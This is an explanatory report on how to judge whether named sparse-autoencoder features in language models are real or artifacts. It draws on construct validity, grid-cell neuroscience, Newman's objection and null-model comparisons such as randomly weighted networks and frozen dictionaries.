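# Stable relations between features as evidence that an interpreted feature is real

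## What an interpreted feature is, and what it would mean for it to be real

In neural network research, a feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as the language of a sentence or the presence of a dog in a photograph. An interpreted feature is one that someone has named. Most people who look for features work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computation as well as its outputs. Much of their work is on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one.

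At each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token. The individual numbers are often called neurons. The simplest hope was that each neuron would stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. But many real neurons respond strongly to several things that have nothing obvious in common, so researchers moved from single neurons to directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons.

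Researchers do not yet use the word "feature" consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects that go by the name: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit diagram. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a second confusion, between the thing inside the network that carries a meaning, which philosophers call the vehicle, and the meaning it carries, which they call the content. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can refer to either. This report uses "feature" for the represented property and usually calls the vehicle a "direction" or "latent".

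### Directions, and more of them than there is room for

The linear representation hypothesis holds that properties correspond to directions. In its full form an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for property $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that property is present. Adding more of $\phi_i$ should push the network's behaviour towards the property, and projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ should measure it.

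*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts a point made in 2024 by the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, that the usual wording of the hypothesis can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, all the features a network uses are linear directions. On the weak reading, some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong reading, such as days of the week laid out on a circle. The weak reading can't be refuted, because any failure can be attributed to a feature that was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues want each claim to be about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one stated set of inputs. That standard seems right, and most feature names don't meet it.

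If properties are directions, a network might seem limited to as many properties as it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis says otherwise. Elhage and colleagues built a small model to show how, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes as

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b).$$

The model compresses a list of feature strengths $f$ into a shorter vector $x$, then computes an estimate of $f$ from $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

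Suppose two neurons store three features, with the three directions spread 120 degrees apart and $b$ set to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If two features are active together, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come back at half strength. The packing therefore works well as long as features rarely occur at the same time. Elhage and colleagues found that as features became sparser, their trained models stored extra ones in directions that were no longer at right angles. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, each interfering only slightly with the rest.

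Superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and the tools built to undo superposition can produce interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

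### How a sparse autoencoder works

The commonest of those tools is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set is its dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

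$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which drives most latents to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|_2$ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

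An example with two neurons shows what this loss rewards. Suppose a network's first neuron has an activation of 3 whenever a word starts with S, and its second has an activation of 4 whenever the word is "short". Then "sun" has the activation (3, 0) and "short" has (3, 4). We can compare two dictionaries of two latents each, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and no decoder biases.

| | Directions | Activities on "sun" | Activities on "short" | Loss on "short" |
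|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 0 | 3 and 4 | 0.7 |
| Dictionary B | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 3 and 0 | 0 and 5 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. Dictionary A matches how the network was set up, but it has a higher loss than B because it needs two active latents where B needs one. Minimizing the loss would also lower B's activation from 5 to 4.95, since this adds only 0.0025 of error and reduces the penalty by 0.005. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage. Newer SAEs avoid it by replacing the penalty with a cap on the number of active latents, but with a cap of one they would still end up with B.

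Templeton and colleagues applied the method at scale to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### How a latent gets its name

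The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Increasingly, they use a language model for the second step. Templeton and colleagues named one latent in the largest of the Claude dictionaries after the Golden Gate Bridge because its top examples all mentioned the bridge.

They then tested the name in two ways. For specificity, they had a second language model rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the latent was active. Strong activations fitted the label, while weaker ones extended to other bridges and tourist sights. For influence, they set the latent to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They acknowledge that it was harder to establish whether the latent fires every time the bridge comes up. A name based on the top examples is most reliable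 where the latent is most active, which can be a small part of its range. The rest of the range may include activations on unrelated text, as in the title case of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026).

### Four things "real" can mean

Someone who calls a latent a real feature may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the property is present in the activations, where a simple classifier, called a probe, can read it out. A probe can sometimes read out a property that has no latent of its own. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that probes recovered measures of an event's shape with $R^2$ between 0.46 and 0.65 (1 would be perfect), although no single latent the researchers tested carried them. Likewise, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough,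 but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

A stronger claim is that the network learned the feature, meaning that training put it there. The feature's presence does not show this, because activations are computed from the input and carry a good deal of information about it whatever the weights are. Even networks with random weights yield latents that people can name.

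Another question is whether the network relies on the feature when it computes its output. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a network forms a representation as logically separate from the claim that it uses it, and only an intervention can test the second. The usual intervention is ablation, which removes a feature's contribution to see what changes downstream. Ablation can wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use a feature. The neutrino model, for example, held a measure of event quality spread over many latents, so deleting any one of them would not be decisive even if the network depended on the whole.

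Finally, the feature may match a human concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers first tried. So a poor match with a human concept doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact, and a good match may reflect the person who chose the label more than the network.

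The S-words show how these can differ. What happened in dictionary B is called absorption, and it occurs in SAEs trained on language models. Barez and colleagues use the same pair, a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. The property is still present on "short", and a probe would find it. The "starts with S" latent looks well named, since all its top examples start with S, but it fails to detect the human concept on "short". Ablating it there changes nothing because it is already at zero, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the word's first letter.

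The relations between the latents in dictionary B are also wrong. The two latents have a cosine of 0.6 and never fire together, whereas the two properties in the made-up network lie at right angles and always occur together on "short". Both relations between the latents would hold on every input anyone tried.

### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is an apparent feature caused by something other than what the network learned. The cause can be in any of four places.

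A dictionary fitted to activations will pick up regularities in the text corpus whether or not the network uses them. The choice of corpus also determines which features can appear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them.

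Some layers apply an operation such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special before any training. If directions line up with those axes, the layer's architecture alone may explain the alignment.

Absorption and splitting are effects of the extraction method. In splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one latent into several. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of increasing size on the same Claude model, and a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

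Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people interpreted the same directions very differently depending on which dataset the top examples came from. They add that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction.

Odd-looking latents need testing as much as neat ones, because suspicion of them can be misplaced. Many SAE latents are active on a large share of all tokens, even though SAEs are designed to produce latents that are rarely active, and researchers had wondered whether these dense latents were by-products of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them have identifiable functions, such as tracking position in the text.

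### Whether there are discrete features to find

All of this assumes that a network has features that an interpretation can describe correctly or incorrectly. Smith questions this assumption as well as the wording of the linear hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite Smith for the argument that features may not always exist as explicit objects in the network, and may instead be by-products of the circuits that perform the computation.

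A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The counter is a definite variable, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could identify it from the inputs that make it large. A chess program raises a harder problem, because it can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. It may choose one move over another because a search through thousands of continuations scored it slightly higher, and the reason for that choice need not be recorded anywhere in the program.

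It is also not obvious when a list of features is complete. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes separately. Six directions describe it, but a large enough SAE could instead use nine latents, one for each combination such as red square or blue circle, and reconstruct everything with fewer active at once. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could give each data point its own latent, which would allow excellent reconstruction but provide no insight.

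*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong linear claim "almost certainly false" for current types of language model, but accepts that many features are approximately linear. The evidence probably supports both views. This is a problem for any plan to certify a network as safe by listing all its features and checking each one, but much less of a problem for a claim about one direction in one layer.

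Williams and colleagues would go further and stop looking for a single true decomposition, since biologists describe an organism at several levels without asking which is the real one. On their view, splitting is not necessarily a failure, and two dictionaries that disagree may both be useful. But they would also judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Dictionary B does worse than A by that measure, because it leads to a wrong prediction about what the network would lose if the S in "short" were gone.

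## The argument from stable relations to real features

Anyone who treats stable relations as evidence for a feature is betting that cases like dictionary B are uncommon. The argument behind the bet has three premises:

1. A real feature stands in definite relations to other features.
2. Those relations hold across many varied inputs.
3. An artifact would rarely show such relations.

If all three are true, finding that a latent's relations hold should raise confidence that the latent is real. Suppose a researcher names a latent "French text" after reading its top examples. If the name is right, the latent should fire alongside latents for particular French words and not fire on an English translation of the same passage. Ablating it should also reduce the activation of latents for French grammar in later layers. The researcher didn't use these relations to choose the name, so any of the predictions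 could turn out wrong.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had a version of this argument by the 1950s. They cannot measure anxiety directly, so they cannot check a test of anxiety against anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking the test against everything else that anxiety should affect. They called a postulated attribute like anxiety a construct, and they used "construct validity" for the question of whether a test measures it. They held that saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some of these laws can connect one construct with another, but others must involve things people can observe.

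Their worked example is an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Test X might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Just as important, they hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

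Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to many successful predictions about very different things than to a few, or to ones about very similar behaviour. They also warned that high stability can count against an interpretation. For example, a test of passing moods would be a poor one if it gave each person the same score every week.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists mostly didn't take this advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position. *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, sets out a network of six predictions for a typical named latent. The most common check, that the latent fires on inputs matching its name, is circular when the name came from those inputs. Researchers rarely test whether a "deception" latent also fires on sarcasm or fiction.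 Other predictions hold for some latents and not for others, such as the prediction that turning the latent up changes the output in the expected way. These are overall judgements rather than counts, but the objection about circularity is hard to answer.

### Grid cells

In neuroscience, relations between cells have stayed the same even when the responses of individual cells changed. A grid cell in a rat's brain fires whenever the rat reaches one of a set of places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells usually share the spacing and orientation of this lattice and differ only in its position, called the phase.

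Yoon et al. (2013) compared the phases of single cells with relative phases, the differences in phase between pairs of cells. Across recordings of 84 pairs in the same enclosure, made more than an hour apart, the phases of single cells shifted by more than measurement error could explain, but the relative phases did not. Resizing the enclosure stretched the lattices, but the relative phases held in all seven pairs recorded. In an unfamiliar room, the lattices expanded and became less regular, but the relative phases held in 24 pairs.

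Something outside the grid cells might have imposed these relations, so Yoon et al. looked at the two most likely sources. One was the room's landmarks, but a rat in a new room has not yet learned where they are. The other was input from the hippocampus, a neighbouring brain region, but its cells rearranged their firing in the new room while the grid cells kept their relations. Yoon et al. concluded that connections among the grid cells probably hold the pattern together. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* later supported this with recordings of hundreds of grid cells at once. Their joint activity lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, as models of such a network predict.

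The rat neurons that Yoon et al. studied existed before anyone analysed them. An SAE's latents, however, come from a fitting procedure, which can create the relations between them. An interpretability researcher therefore has to rule out the fitting procedure as a source of those relations, in addition to the sources Yoon et al. had to rule out.

The grid-cell result is also limited to cells with the same spacing. Lattices with different spacings drift in and out of step, so their cells can't keep a constant relative phase. A researcher who expected one would wrongly conclude that the cells were unreliable.

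### Where the premises fail

Everything is related to everything else in some way, so the premise about definite relations is useful only if researchers know which relations to expect. They can easily expect the wrong ones, as researchers did when they first looked for black and white pieces in the Othello network.

Angles bring a further difficulty. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that an invertible transformation can make a network's internal features unintelligible without changing what the network does. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $M$. Replace $h$ with $Ah$ and $M$ with $MA^{-1}$, and the result is the same, since $MA^{-1}Ah = Mh$. With

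$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. The two features still fire together exactly as often as before, and their effects on the output are unchanged. Training may favour some coordinates over others, so the angles in a real network need not be arbitrary, but a claim about angles depends on this in a way that a claim about co-activation doesn't.

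A real feature can also fail the premise about varied inputs if it depends on context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a "factuality" direction by training a classifier on activations from Google's Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model it was opposite day. After a few exchanges, the non-factual answers lay further towards the "factual" end than the factual ones.

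The direction might have tracked whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples included. They tested the new direction on a conversation about the model's consciousness and on another in which the model came to describe itself as a god. It still sorted basic science questions correctly, but it flipped on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. Whether a researcher judged the direction stable or an artifact could therefore depend on which questions they tested.

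Both would probably have been wrong. The results fit a direction that tracks what is true for the role the model is playing, which Lampinen and colleagues suggest as one explanation. This explanation predicts that answers the role would accept will stay on the "factual" side in new conversations, which can be tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the general rule that tests should vary the inputs but keep fixed whatever the claim requires to be fixed. For example, a feature for a grammatical tense should persist when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not.

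The weakest premise is probably that artifacts rarely show stable relations. Dictionary B's relations never varied, yet they came from the sparsity penalty. The training text can also produce stable relations. Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces this to the text, where how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The proof covers word embeddings, simple models that give each word a single vector, but the same shapes appear in much larger models. The shapes also persist when the word counts are changed considerably. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those between musical chords.

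A model can learn a neat, very stable circle of months from word counts alone, without any mechanism for working out which month comes three months after November. The circle is good evidence that the model has learned something about months, but it does not show that the model uses the circle to do calendar arithmetic.

### How much a pass is worth

How far a stable relation should change anyone's mind depends on how often real features and artifacts would each pass the same test. If every latent is one or the other, Bayes' rule gives

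$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{artifact} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{artifact})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artifact})}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the share of real features that pass a test divided by the share of artifacts that pass it. Suppose there are 200 latents, half of them real, and 90% of real features pass the test. If 60% of artifacts also pass, then 90 real features and 60 artifacts pass, so a latent that passes has a 60% chance of being real, which is hardly better than the 50% chance it had before the test. If only 5% of artifacts pass, then 90 real features and 5 artifacts pass, and the chance is about 95%.

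The table extends this to a less promising dictionary, in which only one latent in ten is real. All the rates are made up.

| Artifacts that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being real after a pass, starting from 50% | After a pass, starting from 10% | After a failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 33% | 11% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 67% | 10% |

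The pass rate for real features matters much less than the pass rate for artifacts. If artifacts pass 5% of the time and real features pass only half the time, a latent that passes still has a 91% chance of being real. Yet researchers are more likely to leave out the pass rate for artifacts.

To estimate how often artifacts show stable relations, researchers need to test null models, which are cases known to lack the structure in question. If none of 20 artifacts passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 5% requires at least 59 artifacts with no passes.

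The controls also have to resemble the artifacts that actually occur. Suppose four-fifths of artifacts behave like random directions and pass 5% of the time, while the other fifth are inherited from the text or the sparsity penalty and pass 90% of the time. Then 22% of all artifacts pass, and a latent that passes has an 80% chance of being real. A researcher who used only random directions as controls would have estimated that chance at 95%.

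Running more tests helps if they are independent. At the poor likelihood ratio of 1.5, eight independent passes would raise the probability that a latent's interpreted feature is real from 50% to 96%. Checking the same relation on ten thousand more sentences doesn't provide that independence, because if the sparsity penalty produced the relation, it will hold on the new sentences for the same reason as on the old ones. This is why Cronbach and Meehl's preference for varied predictions matters here. Tests of co-activation and of ablation effects can mislead for different reasons, so passing both is stronger evidence than passing either one twice.

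### Sensitivity, reproducibility and faithfulness

A latent can keep its relations on every input where it fires and still miss most of the inputs it should fire on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent they collected 15 snippets of text that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new snippets on which it fires.

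They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new snippets or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor snippets don't seem to explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know which snippets were which rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

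A "watermelon" latent might fire on only a fifth of passages about watermelons, but always together with a "fruit" latent. A co-activation test limited to the passages where "watermelon" fires would show a perfect relation without revealing that the latent misses the other four-fifths.

A latent is reproducible if a second training run with a different seed yields the same latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence alone doesn't validate what a latent means. A second SAE trained on the S-words would probably find dictionary B again, because B has the lower loss. A real feature can also fail to recur if the second SAE splits it into several latents.

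Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish. An explanation is faithful if it picks out computation the network uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues class co-activation as weak evidence of this, and even a successful intervention can be misleading. They describe a case from 2024 in which researchers edited a direction with two parts. One part correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Editing the combined direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

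### Newman's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that people can know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. He defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people who know one another has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

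If any relation is allowed, however, any collection with the right number of members has any structure. Seven forks form a ring if "next to" is defined by a list of pairs that makes them one. Newman showed that the relation doesn't have to be a mere list of pairs, which some might not count as a real relation. Suppose the desired structure links one object to three others, which have no links among themselves. If four objects are named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" gives them that structure. Newman also argued that restricting the claim to "important" relations doesn't help, because nobody can judge a relation's importance while knowing only which objects it connects.

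For any seven latents, there is also some relation that arranges them in a ring, like the days of the week. A claim that specifies the relation, such as that the angles between their decoder directions put them in a ring in weekday order, could easily be false. A researcher who tries cosines, then co-activation, then one projection after another until a ring appears comes close to claiming only that some such relation exists, which is true of any seven latents.

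Large dictionaries add a statistical version of the problem. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs. If a pattern has a one-in-a-million probability of appearing in a given pair by chance, a search through all the pairs should turn up about 134 examples.

Philosophers still disagree about how far Newman's objection undermines Russell's view. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. Only one implies that knowing structure amounts to knowing how many things there are. Newman concluded that Russell needed a relation that people know directly, and he suggested "causal proximity". The usual reply in interpretability is similarly that researchers should fix the relation, preferably a causal one, before they look for it.

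Choosing a causal relation is not enough to show that a feature is real. Many researchers test whether a network implements a given algorithm by looking for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They copy part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

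They also showed this experimentally, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible enough map, language models with random weights passed the causal test 100% of the time, even though the models had learned nothing.

The result no longer holds if the map has to be linear, so it doesn't apply to most published tests of this kind. But networks may represent some properties non-linearly, and a linear map could miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

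Researchers therefore have to settle the relation, the latents, the inputs, the kind of map and what counts as a pass before a test begins. Exploratory work can't always meet this standard, because researchers often learn which relation matters only by examining the data. Cronbach and Meehl's rule for such cases is that an investigator who changes the network of predictions to fit the results has to test the new version on fresh data. A researcher who tried three relations before finding one that held can therefore keep it if it also holds for latents and inputs not used in the search.

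## What random networks and random dictionaries already produce

Without a null model, nobody can tell how often artifacts would pass a consistency test. For a ring of seven weekday latents, the null model could be a network that never learned anything about days. If the same search also finds rings in that network, the original ring is little evidence that the weekday latents are real features.

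### What each null model keeps and destroys

Every null keeps some possible sources of an artifact and destroys others, so beating it rules out only some explanations.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations, and how common each label is | The link between labels and examples |
| Random directions | The number of dimensions | Any connection with the data |
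| Random directions matched to the data's covariance | Which parts of the activation space vary most | The particular directions that the network or SAE learned |
| Randomised weights | The text, the architecture and the SAE method | What the network learned |
| Frozen dictionary | The trained network and half of the SAE's training | Either the SAE's learned directions or its learned firing patterns |
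| Rewired graph | How many partners each latent has | Which latents those partners are |

Researchers have also built controls for particular relations, such as nonsense concepts for angles and permutation tests for clusters of latents that fire together.

Shuffled labels are the easiest null to beat. If a researcher assigns "positive" and "negative" to film reviews at random, a probe trained on those labels will do no better than chance on new reviews. But even a network with random weights produces different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", so a probe trained on that network with the real labels will do better than chance. Beating the shuffled labels therefore shows only that the property is present in the activations.

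Random directions used as a baseline need to match the covariance of the activations, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) pushed the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, along random directions and measured how much the output changed. Directions matched to the covariance had a larger effect than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. A latent that has a larger effect than the evenly drawn directions, but not the matched ones, may therefore owe its effect to lying where activations vary most. Directions that partly cancelled the original activation also had larger effects than those that didn't. A baseline that includes them can be unfairly hard to beat, because a latent's direction need not cancel anything.

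When relations are compared with a random baseline, the number of partners each item has matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks wired like a map of a brain's connections. These networks seemed to have an advantage over randomly wired ones, but the advantage disappeared when the random networks kept each node's number of connections. Latents that fire on a large share of tokens could mislead in the same way, because they will fire alongside almost every other latent.

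*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which studied relations between genes, went further by shuffling labels only among pairs of genes with similarly correlated activity and similar numbers of neighbours. A researcher who claims that two latents have a relation beyond firing together could likewise shuffle labels only among pairs of latents that co-fire equally often.

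Some nulls are so weak that almost any dictionary would pass. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) shuffled activations among latents, using the same random permutation throughout. The number and strength of active latents stayed the same, but reconstruction became much worse in three language models. Shuffling should also worsen reconstruction for a dictionary of random directions if its encoder has adapted to them. The result is therefore good evidence that an SAE's encoder and decoder fit each other, but poor evidence that the network itself uses the SAE's directions.

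### Nameable latents from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised-weights null to Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on several layers of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared the trained network with three random versions:

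- the network with the weights it had before training
- the network with new random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained values kept for the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and for the matching weights at its output

As a further control, they fed noise to the trained network. Each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so the network could not recognise repeated words.

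They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model label them. To score a label, they gave the language model the label and text snippets with some tokens marked, and asked it whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

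The sampled latents suggest why. In the networks with their initial weights, one latent fired on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". A random network applies the same weights to a token every time it appears, so the token tends to produce similar activations, and an SAE can give it a latent. The labels sometimes made these latents seem less simple than they were. One latent from a re-randomised network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as a latent for nouns about having authority over something.

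Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the networks. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

written here in bits. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and their latents did not become more complex in later layers.

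High entropy alone is not enough, because the latents from the noise control had high entropy but no sensible labels. Unlike both controls, the trained networks had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels. Entropy is still a crude measure, because a latent for eight words about kindness can have the same entropy as a latent for eight unrelated words. But it seems to track something about quality, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that fail to reappear after retraining tend to have lower entropy.

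Several researchers thought these results revealed more about the scoring than about SAEs. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, because "fires on this word" is a complete and testable label. Another cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. That experiment also yielded many single-token latents, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

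A different reply is that a random network preserves real structure in its input, and Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The features are just as sparse as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that finds them has correctly found features of the text, but the network didn't learn them.

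The architecture may also add structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed data through small random networks, SAEs could often represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They left open whether added structure or structure preserved from the input matters more for Pythia. Preserved structure would help to explain an earlier finding that SAEs work much better on trained chess networks than on random ones. A knight fork is a pattern across several squares, so it need not appear sparsely in the input the way a word does.

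### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity.

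When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, a type of SAE, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while the fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK fixes the number of active latents for every activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule makes it harder for the SAE to find alternative solutions.

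They also tried a more realistic version, in which the most common features could appear in one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in about 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Even stable relations between latents in the other three dictionaries would mostly connect the wrong directions.

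TopK's success is evidence against the claim that SAEs can't recover features. But it doesn't show which SAEs to trust on a real network, where TopK dictionaries with random parts also came close to fully trained ones.

For those tests, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three baselines. In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder's directions are random and fixed, while the encoder learns when to use each one. In the frozen encoder baseline, the decoder learns, but what each latent responds to is random and fixed, apart from a learned threshold. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder's directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

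The headline interpretability scores were 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline score is the best on that measure, and they don't all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder achieved the best editing score and came within 0.01 of the best interpretability score, while the frozen decoder achieved the best probing score. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma.

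| | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
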